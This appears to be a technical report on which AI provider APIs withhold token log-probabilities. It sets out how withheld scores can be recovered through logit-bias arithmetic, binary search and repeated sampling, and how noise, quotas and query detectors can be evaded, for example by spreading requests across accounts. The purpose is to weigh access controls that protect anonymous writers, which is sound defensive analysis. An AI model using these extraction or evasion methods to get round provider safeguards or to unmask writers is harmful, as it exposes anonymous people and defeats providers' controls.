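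Preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 returned logprobs at first. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests that had worked until that day failed with the message that logprobs were "not supported for this model". Another user found that logprobs had also stopped working on Gemini 2.5. The Gemini 2.5 failure may have been temporary, because logprobs worked on that model for a developer who later asked about the newer ones.

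That developer, J_Kvt, had tried both Vertex AI and Google AI Studio, and asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing logprobs were a bug or a deliberate decision, and whether the feature would return. The reply, from August 2026, confirmed that this was intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs, but didn't address future models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but the earlier error message is consistent with it. Neither shows what Gemini 4 returns, so an auditor has to test it directly.

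### Anthropic

Anthropic's interface returns the least of the three. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* explains how to use Claude with software written for OpenAI's interface. As of November 24, 2026, this compatibility layer ignored requests for logprobs, alternatives and logit bias. The page directs developers to Anthropic's native interface for several other missing features, such as prompt caching, but not for these three.

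The layer silently ignores most unsupported settings, so a request for logprobs gets an ordinary reply with no error, and the logprobs field is always empty. An automated test that only checked whether the request succeeded would wrongly record the feature as available.

Sampling settings are nearly fixed as well. On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic rejects temperatures below 1 and treats anything above 1 as 1. Someone can still estimate name scores by collecting many replies, but they can't raise the temperature to make refusals less common.

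The top-p setting hides a little more. These models accept only a value of 0.99, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 99 percent and discards the rest. In the invented example, with single-token replies, the refusal at 0.98 and name A at 0.012 add up to 0.992, so B and C would never appear, however many replies someone collected. The replies wouldn't reveal the gap between A and B, but A, the leading candidate, would still appear about once in 80 replies.

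Collecting replies also takes more requests, because Anthropic returns one reply per request through this layer, while OpenAI's Completions interface could return up to 128. Claude 5 models reason by default before they answer, and the layer doesn't show that reasoning. A name's share of the replies therefore reflects many lines of reasoning rather than a single next-token distribution, though it may still be good evidence of who wrote a text.

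### The interfaces in December 2026

The dates in this table are those of the latest evidence. "Fixed" means that users can't choose a temperature.

| Models | Date | Input-token logprobs | Output-token logprobs | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI babbage-002 and davinci-002 | Shutdown date September 28, 2026 | Yes, until shutdown | Yes, until shutdown | Adjustable until shutdown |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | Retires January 14, 2027 | No | Yes | Adjustable |
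| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | November 25, 2026 | No | Apparently, with reasoning off | Apparently adjustable with reasoning off |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | November 25, 2026 | No | No | Fixed |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Probably not | Probably not | Probably fixed |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2026 | No | Yes, with up to 20 alternatives | Adjustable |
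| Google Gemini 3.X | August 2026 | No | No | Adjustable |
| Google Gemini 4 | Needs a test | Needs a test | Needs a test | Needs a test |
| Anthropic Claude 4.7 and later, through the compatibility layer | November 24, 2026 | No | No | Fixed at 1 |

Now that the old base models are gone, no OpenAI, Google or Anthropic model whose row is settled offers direct text scoring. Text can still be scored slowly, one token at a time, wherever an interface returns alternatives and the model will continue a text. The strongest models in the table don't return alternatives, so the main method left to test on them is scoring names from repeated replies.

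Auditors should fill in the same rows for xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. They should test each company's own interface separately from those of other companies that host its open-weight models, because the host decides which scores to return.

### Why the scores disappeared

The companies have said little about their reasons, and what they have said is mostly about retiring old products.

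| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI stops planning new public models for the Completions interface | A focus on its chat interface |
| October 2023 | OpenAI withdraws input-token logprobs from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | None |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview without logprobs | None |
| By August 2026 | Google withdraws output-token logprobs from Gemini 3.X | None beyond "working as intended" |
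| September 28, 2026 | Shutdown date for OpenAI's two base models and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Reliability, easier model choice and declining usage |
| By November 25, 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 guide rules out logprobs with reasoning on | None |

Anthropic likewise gives no reason for ignoring logprobs and logit bias or for rejecting lower temperatures. When OpenAI used similar wording to explain another group of model retirements in April 2026, a customer in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* objected that simpler model selection didn't justify shutting down models people had relied on for years.

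Users have guessed, without offering evidence, at why log-probabilities are unavailable for some models. Some suspected that OpenAI wanted to stop people from measuring the perplexity of texts they chose. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user thought the company had dropped the feature because it was already running a separate calculation to hide some of the probabilities. A Gemini user wondered whether Google was moving the models from preview to production.

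None of the companies mentions privacy or anonymous writers in its stated reasons, so the missing scores shouldn't be treated as a safeguard that a company has promised to maintain. OpenAI restored output-token logprobs with GPT-5.1, apparently without announcing it, and any of these companies could do the same. Anyone who relies on the scores being unavailable should repeat the tests with every new model.

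## Estimating scores that an interface withholds

A user who can't read a token's log-probability may still be able to work it out by changing the model's output in a known way or by collecting many replies. Whether this defeats a safeguard depends largely on how many requests it takes, which a defender can count. Suppose the manager wants to score a 200-token complaint after a sample from each of 12 employees. With input-token logprobs, this takes 12 requests. Without them, the manager has to find each token's log-probability separately after each sample, 2,400 values in all. Depending on the interface, each value can take one request or about 10,000.

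### Logit bias with log-probabilities

Adding a bias b to a token's logit multiplies the token's weight by eᵇ before the software rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the token's original probability is p, its new probability is

p′ = p eᵇ / (1 − p + p eᵇ)

A large enough bias lifts even a very unlikely token into the list of alternatives that the service returns. The user chose b and can read p′, so the original probability follows:

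p = p′ / (p′ + eᵇ(1 − p′))

For example, if b is 10 and p′ is 0.5, p is about 0.000045, a log-probability of −10. Finlayson derives an equivalent formula in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* and notes that it takes one request per token.

In practice, rounding limits the method. With a bias of 100, a token whose original probability was 0.01 would have a new probability that differs from 1 only in the 42nd decimal place, so the formula would have nothing to work with. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, avoid this by comparing the token with the model's most probable token, which they leave unbiased. If q and q′ are that token's probabilities before and after the change, then

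log p = log p′ − b − log q′ + log q

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) uses the same comparison. When a service returned five alternatives, one request gave the scores of four tokens relative to the most probable one, with very little error.

Both teams wanted to learn about the models' hidden parameters, which required values for the whole vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and four values per request, that takes 25,000 requests for each position in a text. Text scoring needs only the value for the token the writer used at each position. The manager would therefore need 2,400 requests to score the complaint, or up to 4,800 with the more stable formula, which also requires the unbiased probability of the top token. Getting four values at once helps with name scoring, where the candidates' names are alternatives at the same position, but not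 with text scoring, where each position requires a new prompt.

Restricting the size of the bias wouldn't have been enough to hide the values. Carlini and colleagues considered a service that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of −1. Lowering an unlikely token's logit by 1 shifts a little of its probability to the other tokens, including the top one. If the unlikely token had a probability of 0.01, the top token's log-probability rises by 0.0063 nats, and a caller can calculate the 0.01 from that rise. For a token with a probability of 0.0001, the rise is only 0.00006 nats, so this method depends on the service returning very precise numbers.

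Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's service could return slightly different probabilities for identical requests. They suggest that several copies of the model may have been running on different hardware. Someone comparing two candidates could mistake a difference between copies for a difference in style, although random differences would partly cancel over a long text.

### OpenAI's change in March 2024

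According to the blog post accompanying *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers built a working demonstration of the parameter extraction in November 2023 and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its service after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024.

OpenAI continued to accept logit bias and return logprobs, but the bias no longer affected the returned logprobs. A user in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* noticed that a bias could still change which token the model chose, while the reported logprobs stayed the same. The formulas above no longer worked because they need the probability after the bias. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another user reported that the service now returned up to 20 alternatives instead of five. Customers could therefore see more of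 the likely tokens directly, but could no longer use a bias to bring an unlikely one into the list.

The log-probabilities that the interface does show may also be inexact. A user in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* claims that OpenAI leaves out special tokens, such as the one that starts a function call, and rescales the rest. Suppose these tokens had a combined probability of 30 percent after A's sample and zero after B's. Rescaling would then add 0.36 nats to A's score at that position, about seven times the typical preference of 0.05 nats in the earlier example. This error wouldn't affect name scoring, because rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two names at the same position.

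### Searching without log-probabilities

Logit bias can reveal the gap between two tokens' logits even when the service returns only text. At a temperature of 0, the model picks the token with the highest logit. A user can raise the bias on another token until the model picks it, and the smallest bias that does this equals the gap. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) find this bias by binary search, which tries the middle of the possible range and discards half of it after each reply.

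If the gap is between 0 and 100 nats, ten requests narrow it to a range about 0.1 nats wide. The midpoint of that range has a typical error of 0.03 nats. Over 200 tokens, independent errors of this size add up to about 0.4 nats, which is small compared with many differences between authors. The search relies on the service giving the same reply to the same request, so the variation that Finlayson and colleagues observed could make it keep the wrong half of the range.

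*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes how to convert a logit gap into a log-probability when the service also returns the logprob of the most probable token. If that token has a logprob of −0.9 and the writer's token overtakes it at a bias of 5.2, the writer's token has a logprob of −6.1. With one request for the top token and ten for the search at each position, the manager would need 26,400 requests to score the complaint after all 12 samples.

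If the service returns no logprobs at all, comparing gaps can favor the wrong author. Suppose a word's log-probability is 5.2 nats below the top token's after A's sample and 5.0 below it after B's. If the top token has a probability of 0.4 after A's sample and 0.2 after B's, the word's probabilities are about 0.0022 and 0.0013, so the word fits A better even though its gap is smaller for B. The manager would have to estimate the top token's probability too, which takes more searches or many sampled replies. Name scoring doesn't need that estimate when each name is a single token, because the difference between two names' gaps is the difference between their log-probabilities.

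Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of requests by changing the bias on many tokens at once. Their best method needed 3.7 requests per value, compared with 10 for a simple search, and was more precise. It reduces requests only for tokens at the same position, so it wouldn't help the manager much in scoring the complaint.

They also calculated the fewest requests such a search could need. A reply that can be any of 300 tokens contains at most log₂ 300, or about 8.2, bits of information. Recovering each logit to a useful precision therefore takes at least 1.5 to 3.6 requests, depending on how precise the estimate must be. Their best method is close to that limit.

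The calculation assumes that the logits are unrelated, but in most language models they are closely related. The last layer computes the logits for the whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this list had about 4,096 entries in gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with a vocabulary of about 100,000. Once someone has worked out how the logits are related, about 4,096 of them determine all the others. With five logprobs per reply, a full distribution then takes about 800 requests instead of 25,000. The preparation is expensive, but one person can do it and share the result, so a defender shouldn't assume that every user has to repeat it.

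Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering a full distribution without logprobs takes 800,000 requests. That figure appears to use a base-10 logarithm. Binary search halves the range at each step, so the calculation should use base 2, which gives about 2.7 million requests. The error makes hiding logprobs look less effective than it is. However, the manager doesn't need a full distribution to score a text when the service returns the top token's logprob.

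### Which services still accept a bias

OpenAI still describes logit bias on a help page, but its current reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A documented setting may also have no effect. One user in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* gave the word "blog" a bias of −100, which should almost always block it, but the model still produced it. The user later reported that the bias worked only if the request left out both temperature and top-p. If that still holds, the bias would do nothing in a search that sets the temperature to 0.

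According to the blog post, Anthropic had never let customers set a logit bias as of March 2024. Its compatibility layer still ignored the setting in November 2026. Google's 2024 change limited requests that combined a bias with logprobs, so it is unclear whether its newest models accept a bias alone. An auditor can test any service by setting a strong negative bias on a word the model otherwise always produces and checking whether the word disappears.

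### Estimating a score from repeated replies

Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full distributions from a service without logit bias. But anyone who can sample replies can estimate a token's probability by counting, just as with names. With N independent replies, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true probability p, is

√((1 − p) / (pN))

Estimating a probability of 0.01 with a relative error of 10 percent takes 9,900 replies. That error is about 0.1 nats in the log-probability.

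Suppose that each of the complaint's 200 tokens has a probability of 0.01. Scoring the complaint after one employee's sample then takes about 2 million replies. If the errors of 0.1 nats per token are independent, the total score has an error of 0.1 × √200, or about 1.4 nats. With input-token logprobs, the manager could get the same score from one request with no sampling error.

Comparing two candidates takes 4 million replies, 2 million for each, and the error in the gap between their scores is 2 nats. The gap for the film review discussed earlier was 6.1 nats, about three times that error, so counting would probably rank two such candidates in the same order as the exact scores. Using fewer replies saves money but quickly makes the ranking unreliable. With 100,000 replies per candidate, the error in each score would be about 6.3 nats, larger than the gap itself.

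In real texts, some tokens need far more replies than others. A token with a probability of 0.5 needs 100 replies for the same precision, but one with a probability of 0.0001 needs about a million. Suppose the complaint has 190 tokens of the first kind and ten of the second. The 190 take 19,000 replies in total, and the ten take about 10 million. Someone could skip the ten and get a partial score with far fewer replies, but would lose the evidence from the most unusual words. It would take an experiment to find out how well the partial score identifies authors.

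Counting also fails when a token never appears, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) describes a method that avoids this by drawing until the right outcome appears and estimating the log-likelihood from the number of draws. For a token with a probability of 0.01, this takes 100 draws on average, but a single estimate has an error of about 1.3 nats. Averaging enough estimates to match the 1.4-nat total error would take about 3.2 million replies per candidate, more than simple counting requires.

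### When rough estimates are enough

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) obtained useful results from far fewer replies. Their method, described in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, tests whether a model saw a text in training. Like text scoring, it compares the likelihood of the same text after different opening passages. They estimated each word's probability from 100 sampled replies on most open-weight models and ten on commercial ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of unseen texts, the method detected an average of 42 percent of training texts across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

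A word with a probability of 0.01 does not appear in any of ten replies about 90 percent of the time. Niu and colleagues therefore used embeddings to give partial credit for sampled words with similar meanings. This makes sense for detecting training texts, but it could remove much of the evidence about authors, because embeddings barely distinguish choices such as "upon" and "on".

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also uses rough estimates, to test whether one model derives from another. On the open-weight model OLMo-7B, the correlation between estimated and actual probabilities was 0.71 with one reply per prompt, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16. The test used 3 million text samples and only had to rank probabilities that varied greatly from text to text. Authorship attribution depends on small changes in the probability of the same token after different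 samples, and estimates with a correlation of 0.92 could still miss those changes entirely.

Estimating a text's score by sampling also requires an interface that continues the user's text. Niu and colleagues had to use a special next-word prompt to make the commercial models do this. Settings such as top-p can keep unlikely tokens from ever appearing.

### What the manager would pay

The table gives the cost of scoring the 200-token complaint after all 12 samples. The calculation uses an average of 1,000 input tokens per request, an invented price of $1 per million input tokens, and no charge for output. Each sampled reply counts as a separate request.

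| What the interface provides | Requests | Cost | Error per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-token logprobs | 12 | About 1 cent | None |
| Logprobs that a bias can change | 2,400 to 4,800 | $2.40 to $4.80 | Close to none |
| Working bias and the top token's unbiased logprob | 26,400 | About $26 | 0.4 nats |
| Sampled continuations only | 24 million | About $24,000 | 1.4 nats |

The table's last row assumes that every token has a probability of 0.01. Services that charge less for repeated input, or return several replies to one request, would lower the price. Even so, few managers would pay thousands of dollars to find out who wrote a complaint, while a price of $26 would deter almost nobody who had the software.

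Names are much cheaper to sample than texts. In the earlier invented example, refusal training left name A with a probability of 0.012 and name B with 0.003. Measuring the gap between them at three times its standard error would take about 2,000 replies, which would cost about $2 at 1,000 input tokens each. If training had instead left the probabilities at 0.0073 and 0.0061, the same confidence would take more than 80,000 replies and cost over $80. Refusal training can make name scores more expensive to estimate even when the right name still has the higher probability, but identifying a well-known writer may still cost much less than 24 million replies would.

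## Choosing access controls and counting their costs

At the invented prices used earlier, scoring the manager's 200-token complaint after 12 samples costs about a cent with input-token logprobs and about $24,000 by sampling alone. Most access controls protect writers by raising that price. They also limit what developers, researchers and auditors who aren't trying to unmask anyone can do, so a provider has to consider both how much each control raises the price and who else it affects.

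### Withholding scores for the user's text

Withholding input-token logprobs does more than any other single control, because it stops people from scoring a whole text in one request. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI did this in 2023 by blocking requests that combined the echo setting with logprobs, while still allowing either alone.

The slower token-by-token method still works on any service that continues a user's text and returns alternatives. It takes the manager 2,400 requests and costs about $2.40. Used alone, the control therefore stops casual users but not someone who can write a short script.

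To check the control, an auditor should request scores through every interface the provider runs, including older ones, batch processing and fine-tuning. The auditor should look for totals and averages as well as values for single tokens, because a total or an average is enough to score a text.

### Withholding or capping the alternatives

Withholding output-token logprobs blocks the $2.40 method and hides the names that may appear as alternatives when a model refuses. People can still sample replies, which is very expensive for a text but may cost only a few dollars for a well-known writer's name.

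Many providers cap the number of alternatives instead. A lower cap weakens text scoring, because a writer's more unusual words fall outside the list. It is less effective against name scoring. In the earlier invented example with single-token replies, name A was the second most likely reply, behind the refusal, so even a cap of two would reveal A as the leading candidate. A provider could leave out the alternatives whenever the model refuses, but it would have to detect refusals reliably.

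Capping log-probabilities at the top 20 tokens has almost no effect on ordinary classification. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) tested a method of asking a model whether an answer is correct and reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Limiting the method to the top 20 or 40 tokens changed its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by less than 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both words were missing from the list for at most 7 of 4,883 answers.

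Providers have their own reasons to keep the cap low. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format of production models' logits from 20 logprobs returned by a single request. The format doesn't reveal who wrote a text, but a company may not want competitors to know it.

The strictest cap returns a logprob only for the token the model chose. Someone sampling at a temperature of 1 still benefits, because they get the exact value the first time the writer's token appears instead of estimating it by counting. A token with a probability of 0.01 takes about 100 replies instead of 9,900, and if every token were like that, scoring the complaint would cost about $240 instead of $24,000. Hiding the value of any chosen token outside the few most likely would prevent much of this saving. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims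 that OpenAI does this for tokens outside the top 20, though a token with a probability of 0.01 may well be in the top 20.

An auditor can test a cap on alternative tokens by requesting more than it allows, for both refusals and ordinary replies, and counting how many come back.

### Separating logit bias from the reported values

If logit bias changes the reported logprobs, a user can make any token appear among them and calculate its original probability. Carlini and colleagues consider three remedies. The simplest is to remove logit bias, but developers use it to keep replies within a required format or to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Replacing it with a block-list would let developers ban tokens but not promote them. The third is to forbid requests that use both logit bias and logprobs, which made the researchers' attack about ten times as expensive.

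OpenAI's variation in 2024, which stopped a bias from affecting the reported logprobs, raised the manager's price from a few dollars to about $26.

This arrangement can create a new leak. A strong bias forces the model to output the writer's token, and if the service then reports that token's original logprob, the manager again needs only one request per token. A block-list has a similar weakness, because someone can ban the more likely tokens until the model outputs the writer's. Both designs need to hide the logprobs of unlikely tokens. An auditor can check this by forcing an unlikely token with a bias and looking for its original logprob in the response.

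A bias can leak information even when the service returns only text. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, use rounding errors to recover raw logits, including a shared constant that can't be recovered from probabilities. Recovering two logits takes at most 52 requests under their assumptions. The constant matters to a company protecting its model, but not to an anonymous writer, because it doesn't affect the probabilities. Subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias removed this leak in their experiments, but it wouldn't stop anyone from searching for the gaps between logits, which authorship attribution needs.

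### How much noise would hide an author

A provider could also return scores that are less accurate. Suppose a text is more probable after A's sample than after B's by an average of 0.03 nats per token. Over 200 tokens, the gap is 6 nats. The provider adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats to every logprob. Because random errors partly cancel, the error in a total grows only with the square root of the number of tokens:

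error in one score = 0.1 × √200 ≈ 1.4 nats

Both scores contain noise, so the error in the gap is √2 times the error in a single score, or 2 nats. The gap is three times its error, so A still ranks ahead about 99.9 percent of the time.

For a gap of g nats per token, noise of s nats per token and a text of n tokens,

gap / error = gn / (s√(2n)) = (g/s) × √(n/2)

A text four times as long doubles this ratio. The table shows how often A would rank above B at two noise levels if the gap stays at 0.03 nats per token.

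| Tokens | Gap in nats | A ahead, noise of 0.1 | A ahead, noise of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 93% | 55% |
| 200 | 6 | 99.9% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 30 | Almost 100% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 150 | Almost 100% | 89% |

In practice the gap grows somewhat more slowly than the length of the text, because a sample helps most with the first tokens. Even so, noise that hides who wrote a short message may not hide who wrote a long report.

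Noise of 1.2 nats protects short texts fairly well, but it typically multiplies or divides a probability by about 3.3. A developer who wants to accept only answers with a probability above 90 percent couldn't use such scores.

### Fresh noise and repeated noise

If the service draws fresh noise for every request, a user can reduce the noise by repeating a request and averaging the results. Averaging 144 results reduces the noise from 1.2 nats to 0.1. Doing this for 12 samples takes 1,728 requests and costs less than $2.

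*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when normally distributed noise is added to logits, no other way of combining repeated answers to one input has a lower worst-case error than averaging. The number of requests must be at least the variance of the noise divided by the variance the user can accept. Here the standard deviations are 1.2 and 0.1, so the user needs at least (1.2/0.1)², or 144, requests. At a tenth of a cent each, these cost 14.4 cents, so the guarantee offers little protection.

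Fresh noise works better against people copying a model. In *CREDIT* (2026), copiers had a fixed number of requests, so repeating each input left them with fewer different inputs, and the copied model's accuracy collapsed. The manager has only 12 inputs to score and can easily repeat them.

A provider can avoid this by returning the same noise whenever it receives the same input. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, generate the noise from a secret key and the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. In tests against attempts to learn a model's internal dimensions, independent noise failed after about 40 repeats, while theirs still worked after more than 50. Customers also get reproducible results. The drawback, as *ADS-C* (2026) points out for a similar defense, is that when the noise makes an answer wrong, repeating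 the input always returns the same wrong answer.

Repeating the same noise doesn't change the figures in the table, because the errors at 200 different tokens still partly cancel. The manager can also get new noise by changing the input slightly, for example by using a different email from the same employee. Someone comparing writers would want to try several emails anyway.

The noise also has to depend on the writing sample. If the provider computed it from the disputed text alone, both candidates' scores would contain the same errors, which would cancel out when the manager subtracted one score from the other.

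A provider could instead shift every logprob in a request by the same random amount, which would make the error grow as fast as the gap. But a user could work out the shift by including a passage that the model is certain to predict, such as the end of a repeated sentence. The true logprobs there are close to zero, so the reported values would roughly equal the shift.

Rounding has similar limits. Rounding each logprob to the nearest 0.1 nats gives a typical error of about 0.03 nats, which adds up to an error of only 0.6 nats in the gap over 200 tokens. Rounding to whole nats could raise this to nearly 6 nats, as large as the gap, but it would also make probabilities of 95 and 61 percent indistinguishable. Repeating a request doesn't remove rounding errors, but they matter less in a longer text.

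To identify the kind of noise a service uses, an auditor can send the same request 20 times and then send it with a trivial change. Some variation is normal. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and got logprobs that fluctuated around steady averages. The auditor should then rerun the authorship trials on averaged scores and on texts of several lengths.

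### Daily quotas

A quota on requests with logprobs works best against methods that need many requests. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a Gemini developer reached the daily limit after three calls. At that rate, 2,400 requests would take more than two years, but the 12 requests that the manager needs with input-token logprobs would take only four days. A quota can therefore supplement withholding input-token logprobs, but can't replace it.

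Such a low quota also makes the feature useless for most other purposes. The developer, who wanted to know how confident the model was in particular entries of a structured reply, called the feature unusable. A quota high enough for a business that classifies thousands of messages a day would let the manager finish in a day or two.

People can also divide the work among accounts. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that campaigns to copy Claude's abilities used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions, or fewer than 700 per account on average. An office manager is unlikely to do this, but a government looking for a dissident might. An auditor should use up the quota on one account, then try a second account in the same organization and the provider's other interfaces.

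### Refusing to continue a user's text

Token-by-token scoring depends on the model continuing an exact text. One way to get a chat model to do this is prefilling, in which the user writes the beginning of the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1, requests with a prefilled reply return an error, as they did with Fable 5.

Developers who used prefilling to control a reply's form lose that option. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it for skipping introductions, producing structured formats such as JSON, and keeping a character consistent in role-play. The company now tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt, which applies throughout a conversation.

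A user can still paste a draft into an ordinary message and ask for the next word. Blocking such requests would stop the model from helping people finish their own writing, so the control makes continuation less exact but still possible. The control has no effect on a service that returns input-token logprobs. An auditor should test prefilling first, then ask for the next word in an ordinary message and measure how often the reply continues the text directly.

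### Watching for one text and many samples

With input-token logprobs, the manager sends too few requests for their number to attract attention. The requests' content is easier to notice, because the same 200-token passage follows 12 different writing samples. A provider could look for this pattern and stop returning logprobs when it appears.

Some legitimate work produces similar requests. A researcher may score one test question after many sets of examples to see which set helps the model most. Someone could also hide the pattern by making small edits to the disputed text or spreading the 12 requests across several accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that tools for detecting malicious queries often fail against people who try to evade them.

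They also point out that catching users with several accounts requires a shared pool of everyone's queries, which creates its own privacy risks. Here the pool would hold unsigned complaints alongside emails from the people who might have written them. A provider could reduce the risk by storing only encrypted fingerprints of passages and deleting them after a few days.

Wang and colleagues suggest that when a detector flags an account, the provider should add noise to the account's scores instead of closing it. This lets the provider act on weaker evidence, because a mistake does less harm to the customer. But a researcher flagged by mistake could unknowingly publish wrong results. For authorship scoring, withholding the scores and returning a clear error message seems better.

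An auditor can test the detector with texts by consenting writers, then repeat the test with slightly edited copies and from two accounts. The auditor also needs to run ordinary research tasks, because a detector that flags half of them is of little use.

### What other users lose

Most commercial uses need only the logprobs of a short reply. Dong suggests accepting a classification only when its probability passes a threshold such as 90 percent, and sending a case to a person when the top two labels are close in probability. Another suggested use is to average an answer's logprobs to estimate how well the retrieved documents support it. One developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* similarly used logprobs to measure confidence, but lost access to them after moving to GPT-5 mini. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also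 needed token logprobs for its method, and had to use Gemini through Vertex AI because Google's other interface didn't return them.

Asking a model to state its confidence is becoming a better substitute for output-token logprobs. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) studied models that grade other models' writing, using a prompt that warned them against overconfidence and made them argue for both answers before giving a confidence from 0 to 100. Compared with a simpler request, this prompt reduced the average difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence and its accuracy from 9.1 to 3.3 percentage points. It lowered the average accuracy of models from before 2025 by 1.8 points but raised that of newer ones by 0.7. In the GPT-5 generation, stated confidence was also more reliable on subjective tasks than a method based on logprobs. Losing access to output-token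 logprobs therefore hurts developers less than it would have a few years ago, though they pay for longer replies.

Outside auditors have fewer alternatives to logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues use the logprobs of a single generated token to detect unannounced changes to a provider's model. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods based on replies. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 probable changes. Such a change could weaken a model's refusals to identify authors, so an auditor who detects one knows to test those refusals again.

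Some audits need the model's scores for text that the auditor supplies. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) measures how material in a model's context affects the probability of a given action. The interfaces for closed models didn't return that probability, so the researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether the context supported the action and compared the logprobs of "yes" and "no". They describe this as a weaker test that isn't equivalent to the main audit. Measuring a model's perplexity on an evaluator's own text also requires these scores, which is why *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) argued that outside reviewers should have access to logits and probabilities. Repeated sampling can replace the scores, but *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that it is less efficient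 than measuring them in one pass.

Withholding token probabilities also limits humanities researchers. *LLMbench* (2026) describes a tool for closely comparing texts by different models. Its most significant technical constraint, according to the paper, is that it can show token probabilities only for models whose providers return them.

People who detect machine-written text also use likelihoods. DetectGPT, for example, checks whether a text is more probable than slightly altered versions of it, as machine-written text tends to be. The survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) cites both DetectGPT and work on using smaller models as detectors, so this research can continue without access to a leading model's scores. Ko and colleagues likewise used their own system.

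Forensic and literary scholars are in a similar position. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) lists stronger authorship attribution among the main benefits of language models for the field. But scholars can do much of this work on their own computers. Stropkay and colleagues, for instance, applied their small GPT-2 models to the fifteenth *Oz* book, and the results supported the existing view that Ruth Plumly Thompson, not L. Frank Baum, wrote it. Withholding a leading model's scores hinders investigators most in harder cases, such as short threatening letters, which those scores might settle.

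Withholding input-token logprobs therefore does little harm to ordinary developers, but auditors and evaluators lose a measurement they can't easily replace. That is a good reason to give some researchers access to these logprobs even if the public can't have it.

### Vetted access

Under vetted access, a provider gives exact scores only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Some providers already do this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes sampling probabilities in "gray-box" access, a partial view of how a system works. It cites tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research as examples of deeper access than the public gets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard access levels linked to the European Union's code of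 practice for general-purpose AI, so that companies and evaluators can agree in advance on what a test requires.

The best argument for vetted access is that outsiders usually can't compare a model's scores before and after refusal training without it. A provider could also limit what approved users learn by running the trials on its own computers and returning only the accuracy for each text length, not the scores of individual texts. A contract could restrict the tests to public datasets and consenting writers.

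The main objection to access controls is that providers and the people they approve can still identify writers. Suppose an employee of an AI company anonymously publishes a complaint about its safety practices. The company can score that complaint against every employee's emails, even if it restricts everyone else's access. Two of the four organizations named above are government bodies, which won't reassure someone who writes anonymously about a government.

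*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion, so a company could turn away a critic or a small university. In court, a prosecutor's expert might have scores from a leading model that the defense couldn't check. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the conflict between outside access and developers' commercial and safety concerns as an unsolved research question.

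These objections are serious, but they mostly concern who controls access. An independent body could approve applicants under published rules and hear appeals. The provider's staff should need the same approval to score a real person's text, and someone outside the company should review the logs. If a court accepts such scores as evidence, both sides should be able to reproduce them. Without these conditions, vetted access mainly protects writers from people with less power than the provider.

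### Settings for three kinds of interface

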